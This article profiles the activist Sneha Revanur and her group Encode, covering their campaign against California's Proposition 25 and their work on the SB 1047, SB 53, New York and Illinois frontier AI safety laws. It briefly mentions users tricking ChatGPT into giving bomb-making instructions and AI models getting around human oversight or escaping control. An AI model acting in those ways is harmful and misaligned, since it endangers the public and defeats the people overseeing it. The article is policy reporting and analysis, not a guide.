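# Sneha Revanur and Encode's youth campaign for AI safety legislation

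## Who Sneha Revanur is and how her view of AI risk changed

Sneha Revanur is an American activist who campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). She grew up in San Jose, California, and in July 2020, at age 15, she founded the advocacy nonprofit Encode, then called Encode Justice. It started as a small group of high-school students who opposed a single ballot measure on criminal justice. Encode now has lawyers and policy staff in Washington and Sacramento, and it is best known for its work on state laws about frontier models. These are the most capable AI models of their time, and legislators usually define them by the computing power used to train them.

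Those laws deal with catastrophic risks from AI, meaning mass death or very large damage, for example through bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Revanur did not take these risks seriously when she founded Encode, but she does now, and much of the group's recent work follows from that change.

### The campaign against Proposition 25

In about 2019 Revanur came across a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. She told Drollette in *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2024) that the software was twice as likely to wrongly predict that a Black defendant would reoffend as to make the same mistake about a white one. Until then, she said, she had tended to think of algorithms as objective and neutral.

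In November 2020 Californians voted on whether to use similar tools across the state. A yes vote on Proposition 25 would have brought into force Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law to replace cash bail, the money a defendant pays to stay free until trial, with risk assessment tools. These tools estimate whether a person will miss a court date or be arrested again. Duara (2020), in *Replacing cash bail*, described a system with three tiers of risk and gave the hopeful view that it would end decades of inequality between rich and poor defendants.

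Revanur founded Encode to stop the measure. In *These high school students are fighting for ethical AI*, a CNN report from September 2021, Metz put the first team at 15 teenage volunteers besides Revanur, most of whom she knew through school. (She later told Drollette it was 20 or 30.) They held town halls, wrote opinion pieces, and phoned and texted voters. In October 2020 the group and more than twenty other organisations also signed a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25*. The signers disliked cash bail too, but they argued that the software tools were racially biased, that judges could adjust the scoring scales to keep more people in jail, and that the law would let judges hold people before trial in nearly all felony cases with no bail set. The complaint had little to do with AI, since Metz noted that nobody was known to be using AI in such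 software in the United States.

The measure lost, with 56% of voters against it, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Revanur has described this as a victory for her and her peers, which is partly fair, but a group of at most a few dozen teenagers can have contributed only a small part of it. Civil rights groups and the union of Los Angeles County's public defenders also opposed the measure, as did at least one bail-bond business, which hung a "No on Prop 25" poster in downtown Los Angeles. The result also left cash bail in place.

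Encode now tells the founding story differently. In Revanur's biography on its staff page, Encode writes that she created the group when she realised that strategic advocacy would be crucial to making AI go well, and it does not mention Proposition 25. The older version has much better support. Metz reported it a year after the events, and the coalition statement, which Encode Justice signed, dates from the campaign itself. In 2021 Revanur was calling the problem a civil rights challenge for the twenty-first century, and she had not yet joined the circle of people who talk about making AI go well.

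### Staff and funders

The group first grew as a network of student volunteers, then became a small professional organisation. It had three people in October 2025, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). By July 2026 Encode listed ten, seven of them in Washington. Revanur is president and works from San Francisco. Two co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, run the Washington operation. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, also leads the work in the states, and Brian McGrail is senior policy counsel. Three policy advisors and an operations associate make up most of the rest.

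The tenth, Seve Christian, directs California policy after seven years working for the state legislature, where Christian was the lead staffer on Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the AI safety law that Encode co-sponsored. Calvin and McGrail both came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a lobbying group concerned with catastrophic risk. These people have training in law and legislation, and very little of the original student group remains apart from its founder.

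Encode's funding sources have changed less than its staff. In 2021 Revanur mentioned a $5,000 grant from the We Are Family Foundation, which still supports the group, and The Hindu later named the Omidyar Network among its backers. Encode's home page now lists supporters including the Archewell Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The last two fund work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies, though the rule as worded does not cover AI companies' employees below executive rank.

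### How she changed her mind

Revanur gave her fullest account of the change to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. Qureshi recorded the interview with her on May 26 and 28, 2026.

Revanur said that in 2020 she already believed AI got far too little attention in politics and would one day be a top issue for voters. She expected society to delegate more and more authority to AI systems, and her main example was criminal justice. She feared that the systems would not be good enough, and that people would overestimate them and defer to biased or unreliable machines for the sake of efficiency.

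Revanur now fears nearly the opposite, that society greatly underestimates how capable AI will become and is not preparing for it. In both cases, people misjudge the technology and hand over decisions they should have kept, but the remedies differ. If a scoring tool is worse than judges suppose, a state can keep it out of court, and Proposition 25 was a vote on whether to do so. Keeping one tool out of one institution does little if future systems will be far more capable than legislators suppose, so attention moves to the companies that build those systems and the precautions they take.

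She says that no particular argument changed her mind. Friends who knew of her work had tried to reason with her, without much success. Then OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, during her first year at college. (The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* places her in the class of 2026 at Williams College, which fits that date; she later transferred to Stanford.) She said that using language models every day made her see how wrong and dismissive she had been.

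I think Revanur's own explanation makes this a more sensible reason to change her mind about existential risk from AI than it sounds.

Revanur had been, in her words, a "capabilities sceptic" who doubted that AI would ever be able to do very much. Her friends' warnings all assumed that it would, so they could not persuade her while she held that view. ChatGPT was evidence that AI was more capable than she had thought, but not that an AI system would escape human control or help someone build a weapon. She still needed arguments for those conclusions. She says she has since learned to tolerate a high degree of extrapolation and imagination, which was uncomfortable at first. This makes her less likely to underestimate AI again, but more likely to overestimate it.

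Interviews from the years in between show that her view changed more slowly than the story of one chatbot suggests. In January 2024 she told Drollette that new risks of catastrophic harm had become apparent over the previous year. For example, users had tricked ChatGPT into giving bomb-making instructions, and researchers had used a drug-discovery AI to design tens of thousands of lethal chemical weapons within hours. She also said that people could lose meaningful control of AI. But she wanted groups like hers to prepare for these risks without neglecting present harms such as surveillance and disinformation. A month later she appeared on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI* (2024), whose topics included the "illusory divide" between AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias, and AI safety, which deals with dangerous future systems.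 At that stage she was adding concern about future systems to her concern about present harms. By 2026, she said future systems freaked her out more.

### What worries her now

On its home page, Encode warns about bioweapons, harm to children, the erosion of individual liberty and AI that escapes human control entirely. The law, SB 53, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than a complete loss of control. According to Chabria's September 2025 Los Angeles Times column, *Tech bros hate this college student*, the threshold is the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

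Revanur's most serious worry is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It is also the worry she explains least. She told Drollette that the harm could be irreversible, and she told Qureshi that she was glad to see candidates for office begin to mention the risk in their platforms. She did not explain in either interview how control would fail. Her two examples from 2024 concern a different danger, in which people misuse a system that does what they ask.

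Many advocates expect a "warning shot", a disaster large enough to jolt politicians into action. Revanur hopes there will be none, but if one comes, she would rather it were a cyberattack than an engineered disease, because society could probably recover from a cyberattack and might not recover from the disease. She also thinks governments focus too much on the latest crisis. After Anthropic, an AI company, announced its model Mythos, officials in her view took AI more seriously but thought mostly about cyberattacks, and did not take easy steps to prepare for biological threats. She said politicians respond to events more than to good arguments, and that she did too.

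States matter more if Congress acts only in a crisis, which is why Revanur cares so much about federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. She objects that proposals in Congress would block or suspend state AI laws whether or not the federal rules that replaced them were any better.

Her newest worry is who in government will control powerful AI. She expects the executive branch to understand how capable the technology has become before anyone else in government does, and to leave Congress and the courts uninformed. That would upset the balance of power among the three branches, especially as models become more relevant to national security. She proposes helping judges and legislators adopt AI faster, so that the executive is not alone in understanding and using it.

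The proposal seems odd from someone who entered politics to keep an algorithm out of the courts, but the two positions are compatible, because a judge might use AI to search a long record and still decide alone whether a defendant goes free. Yet her concern in 2020, that busy officials defer to unreliable systems to save time, also applies to this plan, and she did not tell Qureshi which tasks she had in mind or what safeguards she would want. She also said in the interview that the most capable models are not available to the public. If the executive gets access to those models and Congress buys ordinary office software, faster adoption will narrow the gap only a little.

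The same concern led Revanur to say that 2028 could be the most important presidential election in history. The winner will serve from January 2029 to January 2033 and may be in office during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Even if progress is slower, Revanur argues, that president will make historic decisions about AI.

The argument is strongest for the middle of that range, because the winner of the 2028 election would take office too late to govern an explosion that came before January 2029, and a later election would matter more for one that came after 2033. Revanur does not think voters share her view yet. She doubted that AI would decide many votes in the 2026 midterms, and said Encode was looking for candidates who took catastrophic risk seriously and also had ambitious plans on job losses and children's safety, though few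 so far did both.

### Soldier and scout

Revanur told Qureshi that work like hers requires two opposite habits of mind, and that getting good at one tends to erode the other. She called them "soldier" and "scout", terms that the writer Julia Galef popularized. The soldier persuades people by building relationships, managing coalitions and finding the message that suits each audience. Someone who does this too well can master a message without ever asking whether it is true. The scout tries to find out what is true. Revanur associates this habit with AI safety researchers, who will question an offhand remark as if it were a serious claim. She credits them with being right about many things that others got wrong, but adds that being right does not make anything happen.

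Revanur began campaigning at 15, and she thinks this delayed her recognition of catastrophic risk from AI. She said her view changed only when she stepped back and asked whether she was fundamentally wrong about the world. She has also said that ChatGPT changed her mind. The two accounts are slightly at odds, but probably both are true and ChatGPT prompted the question.

Revanur advises other advocates to keep studying in the background and to spend time with clever people who disagree without an agenda. She recommends meeting them over lunch at Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety researchers work. They will catch a weak inference or a wrong fact, but most of them already believe that AI may become powerful enough to be catastrophic. Revanur would get a harder test of that belief from people who doubt it, as she did in 2020.

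## The argument from youth, and the letters that carried it

For about its first four years, Encode was mainly a network of students. Revanur argued that young people should have a seat where today's decisions about AI are made, because they will live longest with the results yet have little say in them.

For years, Revanur has used nearly the same words to say that young people will live with the results. She told Drollette that they had to join the debate over bail algorithms because "that's the system that we're going to inherit entering adulthood". In TIME's 2023 profile, *Sneha Revanur*, she said her generation would "inherit the impacts" of technology that developers were racing to build. In December 2024, Encode's lawyers used similar language in federal court, writing in the group's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* that Encode represented a generation that "will inherit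 the world shaped by the technology that OpenAI is building". The motion asked to support part of Elon Musk's case against OpenAI.

Revanur's evidence that young people have little say is mostly about lawmakers and their staff. She told The Williams Record that members of Congress tend to be very old and out of touch with technology, citing the odd questions they asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. She told Politico that when she visited congressional offices, she almost always met a staffer who handled judiciary or commerce matters rather than a technology specialist. She also pointed out to TIME that lawmakers took decades to think seriously about regulating social media, even after the harm to young users was well documented.

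Part of this argument is a complaint that older lawmakers don't understand technology. Giving students a seat is a poor way to fix that, since an elderly senator can hire an engineer of any age. Growing up with a technology also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Revanur grew up in Silicon Valley and still doubted until late 2022 that AI would amount to much.

The complaint about fairness is better, but it also assumes that older officials will neglect young people's interests unless young people are there to argue for them. The slow response to social media is some evidence for this. The complaint applies best to people under 18, who cannot vote.

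### Climate, guns and AI

The comparison of Revanur to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg goes back at least to The Star's *‘Adults have failed’* (2021), when Revanur was 16. Politico made it famous in May 2023 by calling her the closest thing the emerging movement to rein in AI had to its own Thunberg. Other outlets soon shortened this to "the Greta Thunberg of AI".

Encode drew inspiration from youth campaigns on climate and gun control, according to The Hindu. Zamaan Qureshi, who co-chaired the allied youth group Design It For Us, told Politico that its organisers had been in touch with climate activists and March for Our Lives, the student campaign for gun control.

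Youth campaigns about climate and guns rest on different arguments. Climate damage builds up over decades, so students will live to see worse damage than a 70-year-old politician will. American students campaign about guns because shootings happen in schools now. Encode's case resembles the one about guns when it protests about AI-generated nudes of schoolchildren. When it talks about inheriting the world, its argument is closer to the climate one, and works best if the main harm from AI comes late.

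Encode's tactics were milder than those of either movement. Thunberg began with weekly solo protests outside Sweden's parliament, and in 2019 young climate activists confronted Senator Dianne Feinstein in her office. Revanur told Politico that the risks of AI could justify "more confrontational" measures, and that Encode expected to expand direct action because it had "youth on the ground". Afterward, Encode mainly wrote letters, held meetings and worked on bills.

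### The letters

On May 1, 2023, Encode and nine other youth organisations sent the Youth Open Letter on AI Risks to congressional leaders and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its main demand, based on the generational argument, was for more young people on the boards that oversee AI or advise on it. The groups also asked for better technical literacy in government, Politico reported. The Hindu described an open letter to Congress, probably the same one, that called for audits of AI products and an independent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Revanur said the letter marked a shift for Encode, which had been "somewhat skeptical" about the risks of generative AI.

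Ten weeks later, on July 12, Revanur was one of ten leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups who met Vice President Kamala Harris to talk about AI. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) lists her alongside the president of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, and the chief executive of AARP, which lobbies for older Americans. The Center for Democracy and Technology, whose chief executive took part, reports that the director of the science office that had received the letter also came (CDT, 2023). Revanur told TIME that nobody had treated young people as "critical stakeholders" in AI regulation before.

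The letter may well have helped her get the invitation, but the White House already knew Encode. Revanur told Drollette that Encode first dealt with the science office in early 2022 and advised it on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles with no legal force. When the project stalled that summer, Encode lobbied senators to revive it and co-wrote an opinion piece in The Hill. So Revanur had more say than most adults, though the students she spoke for did not. The letter had requested permanent seats on boards, which is much more than one meeting.

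Encode wrote to Congress again on October 25, this time with the Future of Life Institute, which was not a youth group. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), went to eight members, including Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. It called for a federal licensing system for general-purpose AI and for high-risk uses of narrower systems. Before releasing an advanced system, a developer would have to demonstrate that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. A new agency, similar to the one that regulates car safety, would run the scheme, but Congress has not created one.

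Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute also asked lawmakers to listen to civil society, academics and the public as well as industry. They did not ask for seats for young people. The generational argument now appeared only in the description of Encode as a movement of nearly 900 people representing a generation that "will inherit the AI reality".

Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made the argument from youth again, at full length and with a different conclusion, in *AI 2030*, published on May 16, 2024, days before an international summit on AI in Seoul. The five authors were between 19 and 22. *AI 2030* calls on governments and companies to take 22 steps by the end of the decade. Nine are about trust and human connection, such as labels on AI-generated political advertising and a right to opt out of chatbots. Four concern civil rights, including public impact assessments and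 independent audits. *AI 2030* also proposes a global retraining fund and a treaty banning fully autonomous offensive weapons, and asks governments to be willing to consider a universal basic income.

The last group of four covers catastrophic risk. It calls for a global authority to set safety standards and track the movement of large-scale computing hardware, and for an international research institute modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It also calls on national governments to monitor the training of foundation models (large general-purpose systems), require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable.

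None of the 22 steps would put a young person on a board. Revanur instead told the South China Morning Post, in *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, that world leaders had "a particular duty to us" because her generation would inherit the effects. This duty is easier to defend than a right to a board seat because it does not depend on students being good at making policy. It also requires less of officials, who can say they have met it without including students in their meetings.

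More than 300 people had signed about a day after the launch, according to *AI 2030 AI Policy Roadmap*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The group was unusually broad, since researchers on present harms and future catastrophe often disagree about which deserves attention. But few of the best-known signers held public office, and one who did, Audrey Tang, stepped down as Taiwan's digital minister within days.

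Revanur also said that "age bias" had affected how people saw her members' work. But their age helped them get press coverage. The *AI 2030* site links to coverage by CNN, TIME, Fortune and the Washington Post, and a 22-point plan from older policy analysts would have struggled to get any of it.

### If the danger is close

By 2026 Revanur was telling 80,000 Hours that Encode had little time. That is a problem for the generational argument, because if AI causes a catastrophe in 2029, a 70-year-old senator will probably live through it too, rather than leave it to younger people.

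The young would still lose more, since a 20-year-old American can expect roughly 60 more years of life and a 70-year-old about 15. But older people share the danger, including those in power. People most need their own representatives when those in power can expect to escape the harm, and nobody in power can expect to escape a catastrophe a few years away. Older officials may fail to see it coming, but Revanur also failed to, and the remedy is better evidence about AI, whoever presents it.

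The argument still mostly holds for slower harms. A 20-year-old has a whole career ahead that AI could disrupt, and rules about who controls powerful systems could last for decades. Students can also speak from experience about chatbots in schools. None of this gives them special authority on bioweapons or loss of control, which Encode now ranks among its top concerns. Revanur did not use the generational argument in the 2026 interview.

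### Whether Encode spoke for the young

In *AI 2030*, Revanur and colleagues wrote that Encode, with one thousand members under 25, "represents millions of young people across the globe". Those millions had not chosen Encode to represent them, so the claim depends on Encode sharing their views. American polls partly support the claim.

Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and only 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The October poll found majorities for more regulation in every generation, so Encode agrees with most Americans, young and old, on the broad question of whether to regulate. Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, for the Pew Research Center, that young adults are also growing more worried about AI, particularly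 that it will take jobs. But even Encode's court filing relied on surveys of the general public to show concern about AI, and cited none of young people.

Encode's priorities match young voters' less closely on which risks matter most. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) covered 3,429 registered voters in March, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34, with a margin of error of two percentage points for the younger group. Both young voters and the full sample worried most about AI-generated misinformation and about people ceasing to think for themselves. Young voters put less emphasis than the full sample on superintelligence and sophisticated cyberattacks, and far more on the environment. *AI 2030* included a demand on AI's environmental harms, but Encode's current home page does not mention the environment.

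AI was also a low priority for voters. When the Yale Youth Poll showed them pairs of issues and asked which mattered more to their vote, they picked AI 24% of the time, against 84% for the cost of living. Young voters did not choose AI much more often than everyone else. The poll left out people under 18 or outside the United States, including many of those Encode said it represented. Still, it is decent evidence that concern about superintelligence does not come especially from the young. Encode may be right about the danger, but it cannot claim to speak for its generation when it warns about it.

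### Giving up the volunteers

The network behind the letters consisted of high-school and college students, whom Encode organised into chapters. According to EFF, the digital rights group, they came from more than 40 US states and 30 countries. Encode reported 600 members in May 2023 and about 900 in early 2024. In press releases late that year, it called itself the world's first and largest youth movement for safe AI, with 1,300 young people. In its December court filing, it reported over 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. These membership counts are Encode's own, and they do not show how much a typical member did.

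Revanur was not among Encode's three full-time employees in October 2025 because, as a colleague told Goldman, she was still in college. The earlier figure of a thousand and this figure of three count different things, and a large volunteer network can easily have a tiny staff. Encode's changing description of itself is better evidence that it was leaving the network behind. In a late 2024 release about nuclear weapons policy, it already described itself as "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security", with no mention of youth. It now calls itself a small advocacy team that fights to make AI work for the American people.

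One of the two reasons Revanur gave 80,000 Hours for the move was that networks of unpaid students were very hard to build and their effort rarely led to political outcomes. She did find it exciting that Encode could get volunteers in a given state to phone their member of Congress. She offered no figures, but her account fits the campaign against Proposition 25, where the students were a small part of a large coalition.

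Her other reason was that she could not honestly claim to be "the voice of the people", because, she said, people's views on AI are varied and often half-formed. She did not want to exaggerate support that might not exist. This is hard to reconcile with the line about representing millions, which she had co-written two years before. Her later position is better, though she did not mention the earlier line.

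Encode now brings together groups that already have settled views and lets them speak for themselves, as it did in the coalition against federal preemption. Revanur's example was mothers who lost children to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. These mothers know what happened to their own families, which gives them a stronger basis for speaking than a student's claim to speak for a generation. But parents now make part of the case that the 2023 letter wanted young people to make in person.

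The interviewer suggested that public anger about AI might have made the old grassroots approach more useful. Revanur answered from her experience with the network, but most of that experience came from years when few voters thought about AI. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. Volunteers who got little out of Congress in 2023 might do better with more voters supporting regulation, though they would still be hard to recruit and keep.

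## The state AI safety bills and the fight to keep them

In California, an outside group can co-sponsor a bill, which means formally backing it and working with the legislator who carries it on drafting and negotiation. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that this gave Encode access to many of the negotiations over two AI safety bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and that groups like hers rarely get such access in other states. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who carried both bills, still made many of the decisions.

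### SB 1047

SB 1047 would have put legal duties on companies before they trained or released the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power, as well as some expensively modified versions of them.

Before training began, the developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft of the model and the ability to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use or release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance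 every year, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, plus damages. Revanur says this wasn't really strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. She is right, since the bill required only reasonable care. She thinks the word "liability" was enough to provoke a lot of the opposition.

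Revanur says Encode recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support SB 1047 and coordinated letters of support. Encode co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It later hired Nathan Calvin, who had experience with the bill from the Action Fund and gave the fund's statement on the veto in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

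The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that small companies could build risky models too.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, even if no one used it in a high-risk setting.

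Wiener complained, with some justification, that Newsom had faulted SB 1047 in his veto message both for going too far and for not going far enough. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If his main objection to SB 1047 had been that it left out small developers, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. He probably objected more to what SB 1047 required of large developers.

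### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state protect whistleblowers. In July, Wiener amended SB 53 to follow the report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead.

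The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 is mainly about disclosure. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, but sets no standard for how good the plan must be. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

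| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No use or release at unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

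For a model that only just met SB 1047's cost threshold, a first penalty could have reached $10 million. SB 53 also had a $10 million maximum until its last weeks in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators had cut the penalty, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and dropped third-party audits.

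Revanur most regrets losing the audits, which she described as "very central to the bill originally", though they were in SB 53 for only about seven weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows that the committee added them that month, to start in 2030 so that an auditing industry had time to grow. The committee had also proposed audits for SB 1047 in its analysis of that bill, *SB 1047*. The loss was still serious because, without an auditor, the state depends on companies' own reports and on whistleblowers to learn whether a company follows its plan.

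### What Encode can claim in SB 53

Revanur gives Encode most of the credit for the law's coverage of internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of a model, whether or not the public can use it. The law requires a large developer's plan to deal with the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

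She also said that the law created a secure channel through which lab employees could warn the state about internal deployments. She seems to have conflated two provisions. The new confidential channel is for companies to submit their summaries. Employees can report to the attorney general, through a whistleblower hotline that already existed, or to a federal authority or a manager. The new protections cover only staff whose job includes dealing with the risk of serious incidents. They are still a real gain, because those staff can report a catastrophic danger from internal use even if the company has broken no law.

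The idea of covering internal use came from several sources, including SB 1047, which had covered it, and Newsom's experts, who wrote that oversight was critical for internal testing as well as for what a system does in public. The Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode and Economic Security California Action. In a letter quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it wrote that the requirement to manage internal risks directly mirrored the experts' report.

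Revanur's claim is about keeping the provision, which she says industry wanted to remove. The bill's history fits her account. In July the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal risk, but by September they only had to send the state confidential summaries. The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still called the three-month schedule unnecessary. Somebody evidently resisted removing the provision. Encode was well placed to do so, but so were the two other co-sponsors and Wiener's office, and there is no independent evidence that the result was "primarily" Encode's work.

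A sceptic could still argue that Encode made little difference. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, opinion in Sacramento had shifted after the release of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and the governor's own experts had prepared the ground. Revanur concedes most of this, and said SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory".

She replies that Encode had done much of the work a year earlier. She says SB 1047 built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier models, and drew enough of Newsom's attention that he convened the experts. The last claim is the best supported, because Newsom set up the group in response to the veto and its report became the basis of SB 53. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no such report. The claim about the coalition also has some support, since California's labour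 federation and the service workers' union SEIU both backed SB 53.

But this is better evidence that SB 1047 mattered than that Encode did, since Encode was one of three co-sponsors. Concessions also helped SB 53 gain support. Anthropic endorsed it and praised its reliance on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Revanur herself says SB 1047 may have made things worse by being too aggressive too soon. That could be true even if SB 53 depended on SB 1047, since a bill can both harden the industry's opposition and force a governor to act.

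### New York and Illinois

If other states and Congress copy California, a weak first law could set a low standard for all of them. The next two state laws offer some evidence of whether this happens.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires third-party audits of frontier companies' safety practices. Its legislature passed the bill in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker later signed it. Encode says it helped pass both laws and that its representatives appeared beside Pritzker at the signing, but it gives few details of what it did.

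Revanur said that California's law made Encode's job easier in New York and Illinois, because governors and legislators had seen others take on the industry and get credit for it. In New York, California's example could have influenced only Hochul's decision to sign the RAISE Act, because the legislature had passed it before California's passed SB 53. Illinois is better evidence for her claim. Its legislators adopted audits less than nine months after California's had dropped them, and OpenAI, which had opposed audits in the debate over SB 53, backed the Illinois bill. California's weak first law did not stop Illinois from quickly passing a stronger one.

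### Why states, and why small steps

The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked whether passing laws could work if AI became extremely capable within a few years. Revanur answered that the main gain from the state laws was regulatory capacity, and that their direct effect mattered less because many companies already published safety plans. If Congress does nothing, she argued, "nimble and well-resourced" states will have offices that already deal with AI companies and can act at short notice.

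So far that capacity is small. For an earlier version of SB 53, California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could not cover this without new money. Eight people could review incident reports and bring a lawsuit, but they would struggle to oversee several frontier companies in a crisis. Revanur acknowledges that states often lack experts and secure systems for sensitive information, and Encode now works on how California and New York carry out their laws. The public has had little chance to judge the results in California, where the first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due on January 1, 2027.

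Revanur's approach to legislation is gradual. Encode looks for something a few AI companies already do voluntarily, such as writing safety plans, and tries to make it compulsory for all. Such a law makes the practice harder to abandon, though it can look empty because it tells those companies to do what they already do. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

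The weakness of this approach is that it depends on companies to adopt precautions before the law requires them. It does little to secure a precaution that every company finds too expensive, and a company has a reason not to adopt one voluntarily if it expects a law to follow. Revanur would wait for more support before pursuing tougher measures such as liability. She said that risks might be high enough to need more aggressive laws within a year or two, and that Encode would be ready. But if AI advances as fast as she fears, legislators may have little time to move from safety plans to liability, and a state office that has only collected reports would be poorly prepared to enforce it.

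### Federal preemption

Congress could override all these laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to strike the moratorium from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

Encode says that it built and still runs the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Revanur said more modestly that Encode contributed alongside allies such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. Her version is easier to believe, since a 99–1 vote suggests that opposition went well beyond any one coalition.

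The coalition includes conservatives who think AI threatens the human spirit, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, and singers and actors who want to stop companies from cloning their voices. Encode's Adam Billen runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. Revanur thinks many of these groups would not have found one another without such work.

She also admits that people with different goals unite more easily against a common enemy than behind a common proposal. That could become a problem if Congress offers strict rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for preemption. Encode might be tempted, but the rules would not help a singer whose state had banned voice cloning.

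Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums), had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms to oppose AI regulation. One of its targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In May 2026, before Bores's primary and the November elections, Revanur said that super PACs like it looked more and more like a "paper tiger", because some candidates they attacked had gained name recognition and donations. Her own theory suggests otherwise, since she thinks money works best on issues that few voters follow, and she did not expect AI to decide many votes in 2026.

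A week after that interview, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards.

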